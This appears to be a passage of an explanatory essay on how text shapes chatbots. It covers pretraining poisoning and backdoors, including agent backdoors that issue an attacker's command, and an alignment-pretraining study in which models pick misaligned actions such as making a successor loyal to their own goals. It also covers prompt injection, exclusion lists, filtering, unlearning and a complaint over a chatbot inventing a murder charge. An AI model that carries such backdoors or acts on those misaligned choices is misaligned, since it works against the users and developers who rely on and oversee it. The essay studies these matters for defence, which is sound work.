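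However, filters probably work less well against propaganda than against gibberish. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) argue that a filter for improbable text might catch documents full of random characters, but false claims in ordinary English would get past most filters. So a developer has a decent chance of catching documents like the 250, but not a fluent false article.

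### Whether post-training removes a planted behaviour

Almost everyone uses models that have been through post-training, so a planted behaviour that post-training removes is harmless in practice. The experiments had different results on how often such behaviours are removed.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then post-trained them on clean data. Three of the four planted behaviours needed a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the private text in the prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, favouring one of two products or getting a factual comparison wrong, needed no trigger and affected every user. All the behaviours except complying with harmful requests measurably survived post-training. Gibberish survived even when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the data.

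The fourth behaviour is the closest to propaganda in these experiments. After post-training, one model produced the claim that Texas was slightly smaller than California. Zhang and colleagues counted a success when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative, which is a less demanding test than whether the model makes the claim unprompted in conversation.

Planting beliefs also took far more text than the 250 documents. The poisoned 0.1% of the corpus was 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons, or about a million tokens per comparison if the researchers divided them evenly. That is over 1,300 pages the length of the lighthouse page to change one answer, in a corpus much smaller than a commercial one. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller amounts only for gibberish, so a smaller amount might have worked for beliefs too, but the 250-document study doesn't show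 whether it would.

| Experiment | Where the researchers planted the behaviour | Behaviour | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish or repeating the prompt, after a trigger | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | False comparisons and product preferences, with no trigger | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Complying with harmful requests, after a trigger | No measurable effect left |
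| Souly and colleagues | Resumed pretraining | Switching to German, after a trigger | Almost gone |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning | A backdoor hidden among examples of refusing harmful requests | Deactivated |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Issuing an attacker's command, after a trigger | Survived, more strongly in larger models |

The German backdoor almost vanished after Souly and colleagues trained the model on German questions with English answers. That isn't a very realistic test, because a developer can't write examples against a backdoor they don't know about. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, then used clean data to train the model to prefer harmless replies. Afterwards the model behaved the same with and without the trigger.

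The newest and most worrying result comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, again with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. With one kind of trigger, the largest model produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the smaller ones. With another kind, even the largest did so for only 10.5%.

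These percentages need some care. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the command appeared in any of them. If p is the chance of the command appearing in a single attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)³²

Setting this equal to 92.7% gives p ≈ 8%. The true average per attempt can't be lower, but it could be much higher, since some prompts probably trigger the behaviour far more reliably than others. The 32-attempt figure is the relevant one for an attacker who gets many chances.

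Clean post-training brought this behaviour out. The base models rarely produced the command because they hadn't learned the format of an agent's conversations. The command became common after the first stage of post-training taught them that format, and the later stages did little to remove it. Poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general benchmarks, so a developer running ordinary tests would have had no reason to look for the behaviour.

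In most of these results, post-training removes a planted behaviour when its examples cover that behaviour and leaves it in place otherwise. Safety training contains thousands of harmful requests with refusals, so it tends to overwrite a backdoor that makes the model comply with such requests. It contains nothing about the relative size of Texas and California, so a planted claim about that tends to survive. This pattern is only a guess from a handful of experiments on fairly small models, and at least one case fits it poorly. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned backdoors into Claude models, and the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in the larger models.

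### Acting on a description

A disposition doesn't need a trigger, and it might form without anyone planning it. Kevin Roose, for example, theorized that chatbots had turned hostile to him after training on the Sydney story.

For a document about an AI to change the behaviour of a model that trains on it, the model must be able to use information that appeared only in its training data. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) proposed the term out-of-context reasoning for this ability. By contrast, a model doing in-context learning picks up a task from text in its context window.

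Suppose the training data includes several articles reporting that a chatbot called Tern answers every question in verse, but none of Tern's poems. Later, someone tells the finished model that it is Tern and asks about the weather. If it replies in rhyme, it is acting on what the articles said about Tern, even though the prompt doesn't mention verse. Berglund and colleagues were surprised to find that language models could do this kind of task. They cared about it because a model that had learned about its safety tests from documents might behave well during the tests and badly afterwards.

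The web has many stories, essays and research papers about AI systems that lie to people and seize power. Through the same ability, a model that learns to expect this of AI systems, and then learns that it is one, might also lie or try to seize power.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. The first version got ordinary web text, and the second got web text with most of the material about AI filtered out. The third and fourth got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems misbehaved in the third version's documents and behaved well in the fourth's. The documents included mock news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction.

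The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the model's own goals. The table gives the share of answers in which the base models chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against what the developers or users want.

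| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching synthetic documents | Scenarios without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Each scenario has two options, so a model that ignored the content would pick the worse one 50% of the time. The 45% therefore means that a small base model only slightly preferred the better option, not that an ordinary model misbehaves nearly half the time. Adding thousands of documents about bad AI for each scenario raised the rate to roughly 50% and had no effect on the other scenarios. This is weak evidence that stories about evil AI make models behave badly.

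The evidence for the opposite effect is much stronger. A score of 9% is far from chance, and the 6% score shows that the good examples carried over to situations the synthetic documents weren't written for. The filtering result also suggests that existing web text about AI has some influence. But the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a lot of neutral text about AI, so it's hard to know which of the flagged text mattered.

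Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical post-training and repeated the questions, instructing the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model that had read about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one. One possible explanation is that post-training can more easily correct a behaviour the model has already learned to recognise. However, when the researchers added the bad documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted.

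Timing mattered for the good documents too. In a comparison of post-trained models, adding them throughout pretraining gave a score of 13.2%, while adding them only in the final 1% gave 15.2% with about a tenth as much synthetic text.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a commercial chatbot. Choosing between two written options is very different from acting for hours with real tools, which these models were too weak to do. The researchers could afford only one training run per version. Their post-training was also fairly simple, and its safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking. If the pattern suggested by the backdoor experiments is right, post-training that covered deception directly might close much of the gap between 34% and 9%. Training on the good documents also lowered the models' scores on general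 benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points, and didn't stop the models from becoming broadly misaligned when the researchers later trained them on narrowly unsafe data.

### What this means for people who post text about AI

Someone who reads these results and starts publishing stories about kind, honest AI, or stops publishing gloomy ones, probably won't make much difference.

Tice and colleagues added 5.5 billion tokens. One per cent of a corpus the size of Llama 3's would be 156 billion tokens, or around 200 million pages the length of the lighthouse page. Generating that much text is feasible for a developer but not for a blogger. The model also trains on everything else written about the blogger's subject. The filter flagged about 46 billion of the 500 billion tokens in the main pretraining set. A writer who published a million tokens, roughly ten novels, would have supplied about one part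 in 46,000 of the flagged text.

Perhaps a text's share of the training data is the wrong measure, since 250 documents were enough for a backdoor regardless of the corpus's size. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed amount of text can also shape a disposition in a much larger model, and nobody seems to have tested this. A sceptic would be surprised if it worked the same way, because so much other text already describes how AI systems behave, while no other text mentions a backdoor's secret trigger.

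Dilution is a bigger obstacle here than filtering. A well-written story about an honest robot would pass most quality filters, and deduplication wouldn't remove it if it were unique. But its writer can't control when in training a developer uses it or how much weight it gets, and the timing results suggest that both matter a lot.

Outsiders have a better chance of influencing a model if a developer deliberately uses their work. Tice and colleagues thank a group called Hyperstition for curating hundreds of thousands of stories about aligned AI, which the researchers used in some of their experiments. Those stories influenced a model because the researchers chose them, not because a crawler found them.

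### Instructions that a model has just read

Prompt injection requires no training. The Stack, a trade publication, repeats a description of it as "social engineering" for language models, because it works much like a forged email from the boss to an employee.

A page that a chatbot read in one conversation doesn't influence a new one unless search or saved memory brings it back. The consequences can last longer than the influence, because an agent can't take back an email it has already sent.

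The two kinds of attack can also combine. Anthropic points out that someone could put a trigger phrase on a website to make a poisoned model useless whenever it retrieves that site. An investigator who saw the chatbot break down after reading a page would blame the page. Deleting the page would stop the breakdown, but the backdoor would still be in the weights, and the phrase could trigger it again if it appeared somewhere else.

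### How to show that training is responsible

Suppose a shopping assistant with web search starts praising one foghorn maker, Dunmore & Pike (an invented firm), whenever a customer mentions Carrow Point. What would show that it learned this in training?

An investigator should first access the assistant's model through a developer interface, which leaves out the shop's hidden instructions, and run the search-off test in new conversations with no saved memory. If the praise continues, it comes from the model's weights, but that doesn't mean anyone planted it. Dunmore & Pike may simply have a good reputation.

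The investigator next changes the suspected trigger, asking the same questions about other lighthouses and comparing the rates. When Hu and colleagues replaced their trigger with a neutral phrase, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models trained without the poisoned documents never produced it, even when given the trigger. Together, the two controls show that the behaviour depends on both the trigger and the training data, which is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets. An outsider has no copy of a commercial model trained without the suspect text, and has to use an older release or a competitor's model instead.

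If the praise appears only with search on, the investigator should save the retrieved pages and paste them into several models without a search tool. If a page contains an instruction to recommend Dunmore & Pike and various models obey it, this is prompt injection. A learned trigger is much more likely if the page contains no such instruction, only one model reacts, and removing the words "Carrow Point" stops the reaction.

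A few attempts can't rule out a backdoor. For the weaker of the two triggers in the agent experiment, the 10.5% over 32 attempts could correspond to a rate as low as 0.35% per attempt. At that rate, even an investigator who already knew the trigger would need about 860 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

None of this would identify the documents responsible or show whether they entered in pretraining or post-training. Even if the developer released the base model, testing it wouldn't settle which stage was involved, because the agent experiment showed that a behaviour planted in pretraining can stay almost invisible until post-training. The developer could search the training data for text that links Carrow Point to Dunmore & Pike, then train a smaller model with and without that text.

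## Removing unwanted text: what works for each route

A search company can remove a page from a chatbot's search results within hours. To remove the same page from a model's weights, a developer has to filter the next training corpus, adjust the finished model or train a new one, and it's often hard to check whether that worked. A person harmed by the page usually can't do any of this and has to persuade the search company or the developer to do it.

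### Blocking sites from search

The obvious way to keep unwanted text out of live search results is an exclusion list, a set of websites the search tool may not return. EU law may also require this. After the audit by Maristany de las Casas, a European Commission spokesperson said that providers must block the sites of sanctioned media, including new domains, according to iPress.ua's summary of a WIRED report. OpenAI replied that the audit concerned search results rather than manipulation of the model. If so, the company could fix the problem without changing the model's weights.

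The Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit, tested such a list in its October 12, 2026 study. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search, about stories that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

The models differed much more in how they presented the claims. Among answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and Mistral in 20%. Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. As a share of all 128 answers, claims presented as true made up about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

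One question was "Did Russia take control of Volnoye in Ukraine?" According to GDI, it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from reporting no evidence to stating the capture as fact, so a single screenshot could support almost any conclusion about Mistral. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions, and a different set of questions might have given a very different rate.

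Claude read more pages than Mistral, including more from high-risk Russian sites, but its answers drew on fewer state-linked sites. GDI saw Claude read TASS and RT or Sputnik but never saw Mistral do so. Yet Mistral repeated as many claims, which suggests blocking the best-known outlets wouldn't be enough.

GDI then gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites and compared 34 matched pairs of answers. The search results included a listed site for 30 of the 34 answers without the list, but for only one with it. However, the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other.

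GDI correctly says this is too few to show a difference. The gap is 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±22 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, so the list could have reduced agreement by a useful amount, increased it or done nothing. Reliably detecting a fall from 35% to 20% would take around 140 answers in each condition.

### Why the list may have made no difference

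If a larger study also found no effect, the most likely explanation would be that unlisted sites carry the same claims. When only propagandists have covered a story, the search result that replaces a blocked page is probably another copy, like the Azerbaijani website's copy of an RT article in the earlier audit. An investigator could check this by reading the results that remain after the exclusion. If they contain the claim, the next step is to remove every page that makes it, whatever the domain, and ask the chatbot again.

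The wording of the question may also influence the chatbot's answer, since "Did Russia take control" suggests that something of the kind happened. Asking the same question about villages that no propagandist has mentioned would show how much the wording matters.

The weights could supply some of the older claims too, though hardly one from July 2026, and the search-off test would show how many.

The list may also remove useful warning signs. Claude was able to say that all the reports on Volnoye came from Russian state media because it could see their sources. If the list hides TASS but leaves a little-known site that repeats the story without naming TASS, the story may look more independent than it is. To test this, an experimenter could paste the same report into the context window with and without its original source, and compare how often the model adds a caveat.

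Any list also needs constant maintenance, since a new domain costs a few dollars. And it can make some answers worse, because someone who asks what the Russian government said about Volnoye has good reason to want the government's own statement.

### Ranking, labels and missing pages

A search company can move a source down the results instead of removing it. Product comparisons suggest that companies could do more of this. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, examined 18,263 answers from four AI search products around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The products cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state 34.6% of the time when answering in Russian, compared with 4.0% in Latvian. Exposure to these sources didn't rise before the election, and the study attributes the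 differences mainly to how the products retrieve pages.

Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that the citation rates for questions in Russian about Latvia were 57.5% for Gemini, 41.4% for Claude, 20% for Google AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI Search. Gemini and AI Overviews are both Google products, yet their rates differ widely, so a company's choices about search can matter a great deal even when the same web is available. These rates don't measure how often the products made false claims.

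The same study shows that blocking only the Pravda network would achieve little. Across Latvia and Sweden, the researchers counted 4,531 citations of hostile sources, and only 44 of them (1%) were to that network. The chatbots cited the Russian foreign ministry, Sputnik and long-established Russian-language sites far more often.

Labels leave the source in place and show the reader who runs it. They are rare at present. Defence24 reports that 42 of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media named the outlet in the main text. A developer could attach a note such as "owned by the Russian state" to a page before the model reads it, and instruct the model to include the note in its answer. This keeps official statements available, but it fails on unlisted copies for the same reason that exclusion does.

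Another option is to filter claims as well as sites. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* describes an experiment in which the company added two of its datasets to commercial models as guardrails. This "completely eliminated" false claims on a set of Russian stories, while the ten leading chatbots repeated them in a fifth of their answers to the same prompts. NewsGuard sells this data, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. A catalogue of known falsehoods should also do well on stories it already contains, but it can't help with a new story, when a data void usually has the fewest reliable sources.

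The remaining option is to publish reliable coverage where it is missing, which doesn't depend on the search company. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes most Pravda links to missing coverage, which implies that a reliable page on the exact subject could displace them. A newspaper, a ministry or the subject of a rumour can publish one in an afternoon, and a search tool can return it once it is indexed. The page may also enter later training data, so this remedy can work on both routes, although an effect through training isn't guaranteed.

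A denial has to come after the lie and may spread it further. Answering thousands of obscure stories one by one is also expensive, so complete, regularly updated reference pages may be better value. Mistral's best answer on Volnoye cited a page from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, that didn't list the village among recently captured settlements. This debunked the claim even though the page's writers hadn't heard of it.

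### Filtering text before training

For the training route, the best time to act is before training starts. The Latvian company Tilde tried to keep propaganda out of the training data for TildeOpen, its open model with 30 billion weights, and documented the attempt unusually well. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues trained the model on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages, using existing web datasets (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

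In the first of two filtering steps, they blocked websites on public and custom lists, including domains under EU sanctions, the Pravda network and sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text. As with Chinese state media, blocking known outlets misses copies of their text on other sites.

In the second step, they sorted the Russian-language documents into 200 clusters with Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. They then deleted clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

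The method detects text on certain topics, whether or not it is propaganda, and Bergmanis and colleagues defend this choice. Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison and severely restricts what people may say about LGBT subjects. Most Russian-language web text comes from inside Russia, so its coverage of these topics mostly reflects the view the state permits. The corpus's text in other languages comes from countries where people can publish differing views, so the model can still learn about the war from that text.

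The argument is reasonable, but the filter probably deletes text by Russian exiles who criticise the war along with text by people who defend it, because both use the same keywords. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they risk losing social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

Nobody knows how well TildeOpen's topic filter worked. Bergmanis and colleagues did not systematically test the model for political bias, and they warn that it may still reproduce Russian propaganda. The cleanest test would be to train a second TildeOpen without the filter, but they couldn't afford such comparisons. Training the model took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, or nearly three months on 768 GPUs. Training two much smaller models, one with the filter and one without, would be affordable and would at least show whether the filter reduces or increases bias.

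### Changing a model that is already trained

DFRLab sensibly recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl so that developers can filter them. It also claims that a full retrain is "the only fix" for harmful text in the weights, but that depends on what counts as a fix.

If removal means that the chatbot stops making the claim, retraining often isn't needed. Post-training can be enough, as it nearly was with the German backdoor. Developers can clearly make models better or worse at handling propaganda even when the models have no search tool. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language that put 75 questions on 14 propaganda narratives to 60 models with no web search. Anthropic's models came top, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers, which might favour Anthropic's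 models, though disinformation experts validated the scoring. The ranking resembles the gap in caveats that GDI found with search on, but it can't show whether the difference comes from filtering, post-training or something else.

Post-training works best against known mistakes, such as dating the Carrow Point lighthouse to 1791, but too many corrections can make a model refuse harmless questions about the same subject.

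Two more specialised methods try to change particular knowledge. Unlearning trains a model to get worse at predicting a chosen set of texts while staying good at everything else. In its simplest form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

L(θ, keep) − λ × L(θ, forget)

where L measures how badly the model predicts a set of texts and λ sets how strongly to push. This reverses the pretraining step that made 1791 more probable. If λ is too small, the claim survives, and if it's too large, the model loses related knowledge or starts writing nonsense. Making 1791 less probable also doesn't teach the model 1856. Model editing is more direct. It finds weights that strongly affect one fact and changes them so that a prompt about the lighthouse produces the right year.

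Both can work on the question the developer tests but fail on a different one. Cohen, Biran and colleagues checked this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) by changing a fact and asking about other facts that should have changed with it. The editing methods they tested didn't change those facts consistently. A model edited to date the lighthouse to 1856 might still credit the Dutch engineer, who would have been dead by then. Stating the new fact in the context window worked better than editing the weights, so a good search result may sometimes be the better remedy, even for a mistake learned in training.

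Unlearned knowledge can also come back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first group. This recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

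Those experiments used models that are now old, and newer methods may do better. Still, on DFRLab's claim, they suggest that a developer can often suppress a false statement well enough for ordinary users without a full retrain. Only retraining without the text guarantees, by construction, that no trace of it remains. Even then, the developer must first find and remove every copy and paraphrase, or the new model will learn the claim again.

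The distinction matters most for open models. A company that runs a closed chatbot can combine suppression with an output filter and watch for failures. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, anyone can train the model further, and the developer can't recall the copies.

### What a publisher can block

Website owners have some control over both routes, but only for their own pages. They can list rules for crawlers in a file called robots.txt. OpenAI and Anthropic each document separate crawlers for training, for search and for fetching pages in response to a user's request. Google divides the work differently.

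| Company | Training | Search index | Fetching a page for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Google | Google-Extended, a setting rather than a separate crawler | Googlebot | Several user-triggered fetchers |

Blocking GPTBot or ClaudeBot asks the company not to collect the site for future training. It doesn't affect existing models, and ChatGPT or Claude can still find the page through search. Blocking OAI-SearchBot or Claude-SearchBot should remove the page from that company's search answers or make it less visible in them, but the training crawler may still copy it.

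The third kind of visit is harder to stop. Anthropic says Claude-User obeys robots.txt, but OpenAI warns that the file's rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person asked for the page. Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore those rules.

Google-Extended covers parts of both routes. It controls whether Google may use a site's text to train Gemini models and to ground the Gemini app's answers. It doesn't affect Google Search, whose AI summaries rely on Googlebot, so text from a site that blocks Google-Extended can still appear in those summaries. Blocking Googlebot would keep the text out, but the site would also lose most of its ordinary search traffic.

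These rules are requests, and as DFRLab points out, crawlers can ignore them. They also don't apply to copies, so a site that blocks GPTBot but allows Common Crawl's crawler can still end up in many corpora. Bergmanis and colleagues, for instance, did no crawling of their own for TildeOpen and relied on the makers of their datasets to have respected opt-outs. EU copyright law lets publishers use a machine-readable notice to reserve their rights against commercial text mining, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with that law. However, it is hard to prove that a particular developer ignored a reservation.

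Naming every crawler is tedious, and new ones keep appearing, so standards bodies want to let publishers state permitted uses instead. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025. The group has been drafting a shared vocabulary for these preferences and a way to attach them to robots.txt or to individual pages. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced its own version, the Content Signals Policy, the same year. It has separate settings for search, for "ai-input", which covers text that a model reads while answering, and for "ai-train". The last two correspond almost exactly to retrieval and training, but like robots.txt, all three settings only express a preference.

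These controls are little help to someone fighting propaganda or a false accusation. The Pravda network wants crawlers to visit, and the hobbyist's neighbours can't edit the hobbyist's robots.txt. The controls can even make things worse, because when reliable publishers opt out, state-controlled media make up a larger share of the remaining text.

### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. On March 20, 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority (noyb, 2025). Noyb argues that OpenAI broke the accuracy rule in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which also applies in Norway.

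The story mixed invented and true details. ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and it was close on the age gap between two of the boys. Some of these details may have come from text about him, while others could be lucky guesses. No known web page contained the accusation, so there was probably no false document to delete. The model may have invented a news story because it had learned to treat "Who is…?" as a question about someone newsworthy.

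OpenAI then released a model that searches the web. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations*, ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but the incorrect data may still be part of the model. The complaint itself states only that search might make a repeat less likely.

The model and the search tool both changed, so the better answer can't show which was responsible. The new model might not tell the story even without search, or it might still tell it whenever search is off, fails or finds nothing about him. The search-off questions suggested for Maren Oldacre would help to distinguish these possibilities, but even a hundred answers without the story wouldn't prove that the weights can't produce it. If the model never stored the accusation and only had a tendency to invent one, "still contains the data" may be the wrong description.

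noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. Fine-tuning could teach the model to say that it doesn't know him, which seems the best outcome for a private person. Teaching it correct facts about his life would put more of his personal data into the weights. OpenAI has resisted corrections of this kind before. When noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, the company said that it couldn't correct the data and could only block certain prompts, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* recounts. A block on a name would also affect everyone else who has it.

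Regulators may disagree about what needs fixing. Hamburg's data protection authority treats the language model as only one part of a chatbot system and concentrates on the outputs, according to IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm*. Under that approach, a search tool or filter that reliably prevents the accusation might be enough. But noyb's lawyer, Kleanthi Sardeli, argues that companies can't just "hide" false information while they still process it internally.

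The case hasn't settled this. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now handles it, as Jansen confirmed in October 2026 in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. In November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb's case page still listed it as pending, with no new entry since June 30, 2025.

### Wrong diagnoses and the remedies they lead to

| What actually happened | Wrong diagnosis | Useless remedy | What could work |
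|---|---|---|---|
| A search tool fetched a false page from last week | "The model was trained on it" | Retraining the model | Correct or exclude the page, or publish a reliable one on the same subject |
| The model repeats a claim with search off | "A website is feeding it this" | Blocking the website in search | Post-training on the claim now, and filtering before the next model |
| Many sites carry the same false story | "Pravda is the source" | Blocking only Pravda's domains | Find the other copies, label state sources and fill the data void |
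| The model misread an accurate newspaper page | "Someone has published a libel" | Hunting for a libellous page to take down | Ask the newspaper to make the wording clearer |
| The model invented a crime for an unknown person | "The accusation is in the training data" | Searching the corpus for a document to delete | Train the model to say when it doesn't know someone, and check with search off |
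| A publisher's article appears in ChatGPT's search answers | "GPTBot put it there" | Blocking GPTBot | Block OAI-SearchBot, and check for copies elsewhere |
| A phrase on a web page set off a backdoor | "This is prompt injection" | Deleting the page | Train against the behaviour or replace the model |
| Saved memory brought back an old search result | "The claim is in the weights" | Waiting for a new model | Delete the saved memory |
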